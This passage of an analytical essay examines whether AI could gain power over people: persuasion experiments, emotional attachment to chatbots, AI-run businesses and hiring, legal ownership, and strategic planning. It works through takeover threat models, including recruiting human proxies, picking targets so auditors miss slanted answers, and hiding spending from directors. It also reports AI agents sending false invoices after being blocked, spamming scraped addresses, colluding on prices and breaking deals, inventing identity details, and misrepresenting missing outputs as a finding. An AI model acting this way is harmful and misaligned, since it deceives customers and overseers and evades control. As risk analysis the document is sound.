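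The AI could also refuse to work. Carvalho warns that AI companies could cut off a country's access to essential software, which would be equivalent to a national strike. If cognitive and physical work are hard to substitute for each other, output falls to zero when either stops, so an AI that did all the cognitive work would have as much power to halt production as the physical workers. People who had not planned deliveries or managed a power grid for twenty years would have to relearn these tasks before the shops ran out of food.

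## How persuasive AI is, and whether it reaches people

An AI that relied on human workers would benefit from being able to talk them out of striking. Long before that, it would have to persuade other people to give it money, servers or authority. In studies where people agreed to discuss a topic with an AI, it was more persuasive than expert humans. When researchers tested in 2026 whether AI could persuade people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes, it had almost no effect.

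### Against debaters and fundraisers

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to have a conversation and ask for their opinions before and after it. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 AI models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 people. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims.

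*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either a person or an AI model. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

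Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of an online survey panel. Others were the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The researchers also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. A later experiment added professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

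| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Besides these averages, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people, and none was more persuasive than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of people.

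One obvious advantage AI had was that its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers first tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written instead. Measured within each experiment, AI's lead shrank only from 6.0 points to 4.1. The researchers then made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

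At human speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants were barely more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false.

AI's edge over the experts seems to come from how much it says rather than from eloquence or insight into people. It would probably lose most of that edge if it had to speak aloud in a meeting or feed lines to a person through an earpiece. But it might still argue as well as a coached champion, and it could talk to millions of people at once.

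In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by just under 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rerated the policies, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

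### Changing minds and getting people to act

An AI that wanted help from people would need them to act, not only agree with it, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides more relevant evidence than studies that measure only agreement. It reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI talked to each participant for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition, for example against facial recognition or for a fairer voting system. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate web page.

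The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment. The second experiment tested eight strategies, which raised the share by 19.7 points on average. The most effective strategy let the AI mix the other seven freely and raised the share by 23.7 points.

The versions of the AI that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act got more signatures. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. Neither figure rules out a moderate link, because with only eight strategies a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be distinguishable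 from chance. But a developer could not safely judge how well a model gets people to act by testing how much it changes their opinions.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but gained signatures mainly from people who did.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Researchers paid the participants in all these experiments to have a particular conversation. Outside an experiment, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may never discuss politics with it. A person's exposure to persuasion is how often, if ever, they encounter an attempt to persuade them.

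In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured exposure in a field experiment, a randomized study conducted during people's ordinary activity. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

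For 1,422 people, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when it fit naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary version for eight weeks, after which 632 of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

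The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), or a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations, or half a point. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation by 21.

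The researchers had picked basic income because it relates to everyday talk about jobs and money, and they expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across it. After five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, which raised the share to 60 percent. Many political subjects would have come up even less often. Economic problems appeared in 1.8 percent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent.

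People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company or an AI that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more users.

### Why these results are compatible

AI persuades people well once they have a real conversation with it about the subject, but such conversations rarely happen unprompted. The figures from Velez and colleagues let us separate how much of the weak result came from people never seeing an argument and how much came from the arguments being weak.

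Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of meeting at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been:

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations

The actual effect was 0.034, less than a fifth of that. So missing the topic roughly halved the effect, and something else reduced it much further. One likely reason is that a passing remark persuades less than a discussion. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect may also have faded over time, since it was larger among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey.

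Secrecy doesn't seem to be why the covert attempt was weak. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and for one group they told it to present social media favourably. That group's opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

A more worrying possibility is that small nudges could add up over time. The eight-week experiment showed no sign of this. The third of users whose habits offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. Even they averaged fewer than two such conversations each, so the experiment provides little evidence about somebody who discusses politics with a chatbot every evening for years.

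### Moving a whole public

An AI could disempower people by repeatedly influencing how they vote, but it would have to reach a great many of them. If one full conversation changed 21 votes in every 100, as in the hypothetical vote on basic income, the AI would need to have such a conversation with about one voter in 21 to shift a national result by 1 percentage point. In a country with 150 million voters, that is about 7 million people, all shortly before the vote. The true number would probably be higher, because the researchers chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views, and most people are harder to move on a presidential candidate.

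Exposure rises as an election approaches. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that elections and voting made up about 0.51 percent of American conversations with the chatbot Claude in late September 2026. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share at more than 5 percent on Election Day. Most users wanted information, such as a candidate's position on an issue. But in obscure contests, such as elections for judges, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. An AI could bias its advice in those conversations without bringing up the subject itself, so exposure would be much less of a problem.

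Even so, Simon thinks AI is unlikely to affect election results much in the near future, and worries more that it will slowly erode trust in institutions (*AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*). The field experiment supports this view of elections, at least for chatbots that slip politics into other conversations, though a small effect could still decide a close election.

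Winning one election would disempower people only if the effect lasted. An AI whose influence over opinion fell by 85 percent within ten months would have to keep persuading the same people while its opponents, who could also use AI, tried to win them back. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, if both sides had equally persuasive systems, power might pass to whoever controlled the systems and decided what they argued for. An AI that worked for both campaigns could favour one by giving the other slightly worse arguments.

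Even covert persuasion by a chatbot also has to appear in its replies. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers change. An AI trying to shift opinion across a whole country would have to give slanted answers to so many people that these tests would have a good chance of detecting it.

### Winning over a few powerful people

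An AI might not need to persuade the public if it could win over a president or the head of a large company. The portfolio of human proxies depends on winning over at least a few ambitious people. None of these experiments tested persuasion on people with that kind of power, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether an AI could win them over.

Exposure would be less of an obstacle when people already consult AI on the relevant subject, as a finance minister would on taxes when asking it to help draft the budget. Many ordinary users also bring important matters to AI. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers analyse aggregated data from Claude conversations, and a group at Stanford University found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People did this most often when they wanted professional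 guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

Users set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of copying it. But an adviser can influence a decision by omitting an option, without arguing for anything, and none of the persuasion experiments measured that.

A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is also far from obedience. A president who became somewhat keener on a policy after talking to an AI would then hear from officials, party colleagues, donors and journalists, some of whom would try to change the president's mind back. The AI would need lasting trust, which a conversation between strangers doesn't test. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage might not extend to competing with people the listener already knows.

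An AI adviser could become familiar too. Over four weeks, average trust in Velez and colleagues' chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Covert persuasion shifted the views of users who trusted the chatbot more than those of users who didn't, although that difference could be due to chance. Users spent the four weeks on tasks such as planning trips and checking facts, so the study is weak evidence about a chief executive who has followed an AI's advice profitably for five years.

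Speed might also matter less. An AI can give a survey participant 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, but a busy minister may read only the first paragraph. The experiments suggest that an AI limited to a short case would be about as persuasive as a very good human lobbyist. It would differ mainly in being available at any hour and knowing everything the minister had told it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that AI systems with the wrong goals could try to persuade the people responsible for checking them.

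### Recruiting people who are already willing

An AI looking for human proxies could seek out the few people who already admired it, hated their government or wanted to be part of something important, without having to change most people's minds. The petition experiments suggest that recruiting such people is easier than changing minds, since most of the people the AI got to act already agreed.

Even a tiny success rate could produce a large organisation. Suppose an AI talked to a billion users and recruited one in every 100,000:

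1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000 people

Those 10,000 recruits would be ten times as many people as the AI would need if automation had reduced its human workforce to 1,000, but far too few while AI still depended on tens of millions. If one person in 270 worked in the industries that keep AI running, as in the earlier illustration of 30 million workers, only about 37 of the recruits would have such a job. The rest could still rent servers, carry messages, run for office or commit sabotage.

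The rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption, and no experiment establishes it for acts that cause harm or require a serious sacrifice. Participants in the experiments signed a petition or gave away part of a pound. Researchers can't ethically ask people to betray an employer or damage a power line, and nobody knows how quickly the number of people who agree falls as the request gets worse.

The experiments are also too small to detect such rare people. Suppose researchers had asked all 76,977 participants in the 2025 study to do something seriously harmful. If one person in 100,000 would agree, the expected number of recruits would be 0.77, and there would be nearly an even chance of finding none. If everyone refused, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about one in 26,000, and the higher rate would mean 39,000 recruits among a billion users. Researchers would need about 300,000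 participants to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one recruit at the assumed rate of one in 100,000.

Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to recruit for their study, and 4,423 joined, or about one in 1,100. Because the invitation came by email and offered money for a harmless task, this rate doesn't measure how many people would do something dangerous for a chatbot, though it does show how few respond even to a reasonable offer.

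People who refused to join could also expose the plan. If the AI approached a billion users and one in 1,000 told the police or a journalist, that would produce a million reports, or 100 for each of its 10,000 recruits. It would do better to approach only people whose conversations suggested they might agree. If it approached a million of them and one in 100 joined, it would still have 10,000 recruits, but the same reporting rate would produce only 1,000 reports. That is still a lot for a secret plan, although the authorities might dismiss many of them as delusions.

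Selecting people in this way would make the AI harder to catch by testing. Auditors who sent it standard questions would get ordinary answers, because their accounts would not look like those of promising recruits. To catch it, someone would have to examine real conversations, or a person it approached would have to come forward with a record of what it wrote.

### Attachment to chatbots

People will take risks for someone they love that a good argument would not persuade them to take. Some users form strong bonds with chatbots, and this might make them more willing to help an AI or to defend it if somebody tried to switch it off.

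The best experimental evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which randomly varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user. Over repeated conversations, 23 percent of participants showed signs of dependency, wanting the AI more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking AI increased this share by about 4 percentage points compared with an AI that avoided relationships, and by about 9 points when the conversations were also emotional rather than political. Much of the 23 percent would therefore probably have shown these signs even with a more reserved AI.

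Some people are more susceptible than others. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced joint research with the MIT Media Lab, including a randomized trial. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that the trial lasted four weeks and that participants who trusted the chatbot and felt drawn to it at the start became more dependent on it. An average across all users would therefore hide the small group most useful to an AI seeking recruits.

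Companies already sell chatbots that encourage attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which put emotional pressure on users who said goodbye. The chatbots tried to make users feel guilty, hinted that they would miss something by leaving, or acted out physically holding them back. These tactics made people stay longer.

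Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described AI companions that said they had needs, and the users felt responsible for looking after them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Another user's parents didn't want her to go to a concert, and her companion told her they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. An AI that wanted a user's loyalty might behave similarly, but a company that only wanted to keep a customer would also have reason to make its companion behave this way.

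Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when a company changes their AI companion's personality. Such users might well object if a government ordered the company to shut the system down. They would be defending the AI openly, without it having had to recruit them.

Most of these bonds may not be strong or lasting. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, because those users had less contact with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies that found people could form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots,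 but the reviewers did not think the studies demonstrated true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

None of this research tested whether attached users would make a sacrifice or break the law because a chatbot asked them to. Someone who feels guilty about closing an app might still refuse to steal a password for it. Instead of relying on attachment, an AI could hire people for ordinary jobs without telling them what the work was for, but it would need money to pay them.

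## Whether AI can earn money and direct paid work

An AI without robots could get its own data centre by paying a builder to lay the floor, an electrician to install the power supply and a haulage firm to deliver the computers. It wouldn't have to deceive any of them, because renting out servers is an ordinary business.

To do this, the AI would need economic agency, which is the ability to earn, hold and spend money, make contracts, and direct paid work over long periods. It would have to sell something for more than it cost to provide, and keep the proceeds somewhere until the electrician's bill was due. It would need a contract that a court would enforce, in case the electrician took the deposit and disappeared. If the builder fell behind, it would have to notice and postpone the electrician's visit. It would have to keep this up for months without anybody covering its losses or fixing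 its mistakes.

### Vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI can run businesses, has spent about two years studying when AI will be able to acquire resources on its own. The company worries that an AI with the wrong goals could use its earnings to pursue them, according to technews's Japanese summary of why it released Pion, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026).

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending machine in San Francisco. A model starts with $500. It searches for suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The location costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. The score is the money in its account at the end of the year.

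In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score in Andon Labs' simulations, at $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. When Andon Labs began the simulations in late 2024, models struggled to carry out several steps in a row. According to technews, Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after concluding that somebody had hacked its bank account.

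In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic also let Andon Labs put a real, AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office. The first AI gave goods away, turned down good deals and claimed to have a body. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase lost money and the second went better. The second phase introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped. Andon Labs says that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit.

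In January 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 could not manage a profitable vending machine. If Andon Labs is right, her example was already out of date by then. Her explanation, that AI agents were poor at learning on the job and lacked flexible long-term memory, has held up better. She thought these weaknesses made them less successful at long, open-ended projects than at single tasks.

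People can also trick an AI into giving away what it has. Wall Street Journal reporters talked one vending agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An AI caught secretly building up money would face more determined opponents than those reporters.

### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease, with the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) says that Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves.

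Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, including for candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely. In September both the shop and an AI-run café that Andon Labs had opened in Stockholm were still losing money. Rent and wages were high, but Andon Labs said that each better model had improved how the businesses ran, and it expected them to become profitable eventually.

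Five months of losses is not unusual for a shop, and a human owner with the same lease might have done no better. But Luna could keep trading because it started with a large budget. An AI that had only its own earnings to spend would have needed a loan.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each invented and ran five businesses that sold to real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a website. The models could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026, and all 15 lost money.

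| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on profit by what Andon Labs called "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". It spent little on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and turned customers away because it read the delivery rule too strictly. The profit ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model was best at business.

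Claude Fable 5.2 came closer to running one. Its customers bought permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, and 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its adverts made a purchase. The usual rate for businesses run by people is about 4 percent. Fable's five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they spent about $1,711. At the usual rate, the same adverts would have brought in:

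$698 × 4 ÷ 1.7 ≈ $1,642

That would almost have covered the spending, if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. It would not have covered the computing power to run the model, which Andon Labs left out of the accounts. Few human founders make a profit in their first three days either, so the test can't show how the businesses would have done after a year.

A rougher experiment suggests that computing power is a serious expense. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and had spent about $360 on purchases and about $2,800 on computing. The computing came to roughly $133 per model per day, while GPT-6 Astra's simulated vending machine averaged a profit of about $41 a day before computing costs. Running a vending machine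 takes much less computing per day than constant work on the open internet, but an AI business still has to cover its running costs before it can pay people from its earnings.

After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it sent strangers invoices for work it hadn't done, part of a total of $12,431 in false bills. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. Crude fraud of this kind gets an AI noticed and cut off, so it would be a poor way to pay for a secret project. Most of the seven models, however, chose to do nothing for most of the three days, and one of them, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight.

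### Finishing tasks and running a business

A model can be good at the separate jobs in a business and still run it badly. One of Fable's businesses sold two orders of funeral programmes for $338, so customers evidently thought the product was worth buying, but the business lost $503.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 separate tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the models to the standard they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models averaged 65 percent, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task.

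The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A business manager who made the same mistake might close a product line for lack of orders when the actual problem was a broken payment button on the website.

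In November Epoch AI tested six recent models, and again none met its standard for employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in a manager.

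"None" understates how useful AI is, because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task.

Results from other kinds of paid work vary widely. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. According to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent scored 2.5 percent and GPT-5 scored 1.7 percent. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these figures are a baseline rather than a guide to what AI can do now. In July 2026, models scored below 25 percent on a University of California, Berkeley test covering more than 50 industries, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026).

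The ORGWorld benchmark comes closer to testing a whole job. Models work through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they have to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent.

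Suppose Fable had the same chance of success every day, and each day was independent of the last. Its chance of getting through a five-day week without a failure would be:

0.696⁵ ≈ 0.16

Over a month of 20 working days, the chance would be less than one in 1,000. People make mistakes too, but most businesses survive them because somebody notices and fixes them before the customers leave. When an AI is given a task, the person who sets it usually decides that it is worth doing, supplies the background and checks the result. An AI running a business alone has to do all of this itself, and it will base later decisions on any error it misses.

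Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

An AI could make up for some of this unreliability by starting many businesses and closing the ones that failed. Suppose it started 1,000, of which 999 lost $200 each and one made $1 million. It would come out about $800,000 ahead, but a test of 15 of those businesses would have only a 1.5 percent chance of including the successful one. The small losses in Andon Labs' test therefore don't prove that AI couldn't make money on a larger scale. They also don't show that any business would succeed, and somebody would have to fund the first thousand attempts.

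### People who work for AI agents

The clearest cases of AI hiring people come from Andon Labs. The lead agent at the café in Stockholm advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all without human help, according to Fortune (2026). Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop in San Francisco.

These people did real, paid work under an AI's direction. Lee doubted that people would put up with an AI directing them through earpieces, but Luna's staff show that at least some people will accept a milder version. The staff had good reasons to feel safe, though, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, and they can appeal to a person if the AI treats them badly.

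In August 2026 Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. This is the kind of memory problem Cotra described. Luna had given repeated warnings before recommending dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. An AI had managed an employee for months, though with people there to catch its mistakes.

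The marketplace RentAHuman attracted more publicity. Its founders, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, launched it in early February 2026, according to *When AI Agents Hired Me*. People list their skills and location, and AI agents can find them, assign them a physical task and pay them in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. One founder announced 10,000 users within 48 hours. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* says the site is probably a joke but points to a real problem for AI developers.

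The site had much less activity than its sign-up figures implied. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered workers when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, and that about 70 AI agents were connected to it. One agent offered $40 for collecting a parcel. Thirty people applied, but the job was still not done.

That parcel is more informative than the 70,000 sign-ups. It suggests that plenty of people were willing to run an errand for an AI, and that the hard part was getting one of the 30 applicants to collect the parcel. A person could have done that by choosing an applicant and telling them where to go.

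RentAHuman has since joined Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Its profile there describes live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics companies. These sound like real transactions, although the description comes from the company itself, and human customers use AI to arrange some of the jobs. None of these cases involves an AI that chose its own goals and spent its own money.

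### Who would own the money

Luna more or less operates Andon Market but can't legally own it, although it wrote "I own and operate Andon Market" in an interview with Sherwood News. American law doesn't recognise an AI as a person, so the shop's stock belongs to its human owners, and the contracts Luna arranges bind the people or companies it acts for.

A company can own property, so an AI might try to act through one. But Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires company directors to be human, and American banks have to verify their customers' identities (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). An AI would need at least one human proxy, who could open the account, serve as a director and own the shares. A proxy would not be hard to find, since people already work as directors in name only for owners who want privacy. The proxy would legally control everything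 the AI earned, though, and the AI could hardly go to court if the proxy kept it.

Identity checks stop an AI only if it refuses to lie or lies badly. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts, but some websites asked for a date of birth. Fable refused to invent one, calling it "a false statement about identity", while Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice. A bank would also ask for documents, which are harder to fake.

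An AI could use stablecoins without a bank, because anyone with an account's secret key can spend what is in it, and an AI can store a key as easily as a person can. An AI could pay an errand runner this way. It would have more trouble paying rent, because most landlords want ordinary money, and the big exchanges that convert stablecoins into dollars also check their customers' identities.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to create a new kind of company for AI to run, called an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. Identifiable people would have to own it, but an AI would manage it. The AI manager would hold a digital certificate that made its decisions legally binding, and it could give other AI systems limited permission to act. Without the certificate, nothing an AI did would count as an action of the company.

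Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If the law could take these away when an A-corp caused harm, its AI managers would have a selfish reason to obey the law, even if they didn't care about the law itself. The authorities could also trace each action to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues think companies wouldn't adopt the scheme widely enough unless the law required it.

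A registered A-corp would be easier to monitor than an AI that secretly hires an electrician through an ordinary-looking customer. But the threat of losing its assets would not restrain an AI that expected soon to be strong enough to ignore the courts. The scheme would also make it normal for AI to run companies that people own but do not control. It would meet Davidson's condition that people own the capital, but the companies would work as intended only if the owners left the decisions to AI.

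### How much money would amount to power

The 15 businesses took in $826 between them. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby in the United States, spends more than $60 million a year on lobbying the federal government. GPT-6 Astra's simulated vending machine made a profit of about $15,000 in a year, so an AI would need the profits of about 4,000 such machines to match the Chamber's lobbying spending. Paying 1,000 workers $1 million each, as in the earlier illustration, would take the profits of about 67,000 machines. Vending machines could not bring in the more than $600 billion that Walmart takes in each year.

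Thousands of AI managers would also have to pool their profits. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a test in which three different models ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. They soon began coordinating prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. So AI systems will sometimes collude, contrary to what Cowen expects, but they don't necessarily keep their agreements. Copies of one model working towards a shared goal might be more loyal to each other than rivals competing on price.

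No particular sum would give an AI control of a country. The Chamber of Commerce often loses lobbying fights, because other lobbies spend money too and politicians want votes as well as donations. But an AI might never have to be rich if it needed money only to reach the next step of a plan. A few thousand dollars a month would rent servers where it could run copies of itself, and a few hundred would pay somebody to deliver a package.

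An AI also wouldn't have to earn the money it uses to pay people. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, over 100 times as much as the 15 businesses took in. A large company that let an AI handle its purchasing and hiring would give it control of a far bigger budget. An AI that ran an electricity company, for example, could pay the technicians with the money customers already pay for electricity.

Tests in which AI starts a business from nothing therefore leave out what may be its easiest way to get money, which is being put in charge of someone else's. The poor results make that less likely for now, since a board that knew about them would probably want a person to approve large orders. Even if models improve enough for a board to trust them, the directors could still dismiss the AI and take back the budget, but only if they noticed it spending money on something they didn't want.

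## Whether AI can plan against people who respond

An AI that spent a company's money on a project of its own would have to hide this from the directors and have a way to continue if they found out. That takes strategic planning, which means pursuing a distant goal through many steps against people who notice and respond. AI has become very good at long software projects, but a long project doesn't necessarily require much strategy.

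Suppose an AI that advises a president wants a friendly finance minister in office within five years. The post may open only once in that time. If the AI's candidate isn't chosen, the AI may never learn whether its advice, a scandal or bad luck was to blame. It can't see what the president has privately promised other people. Rivals who notice that it keeps recommending the same sort of person can warn the president, leak the advice to a newspaper or feed the AI false information.

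A programmer may work on one system for weeks, but can run the program every few minutes to see whether it works, and bugs don't change because someone is looking for them. Many ordinary jobs are less clear-cut. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that goals often change during the work, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

Slow feedback also makes strategy hard to teach. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training rewards the successful ones, has driven much of AI's progress in coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer can't have a model try to take control of a thousand government ministries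 and reward the attempts that work. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could instead simulate the person it wants to win over and try out arguments on the simulation, though this practice would be only as useful as the simulation was accurate.

### How long a task AI can finish

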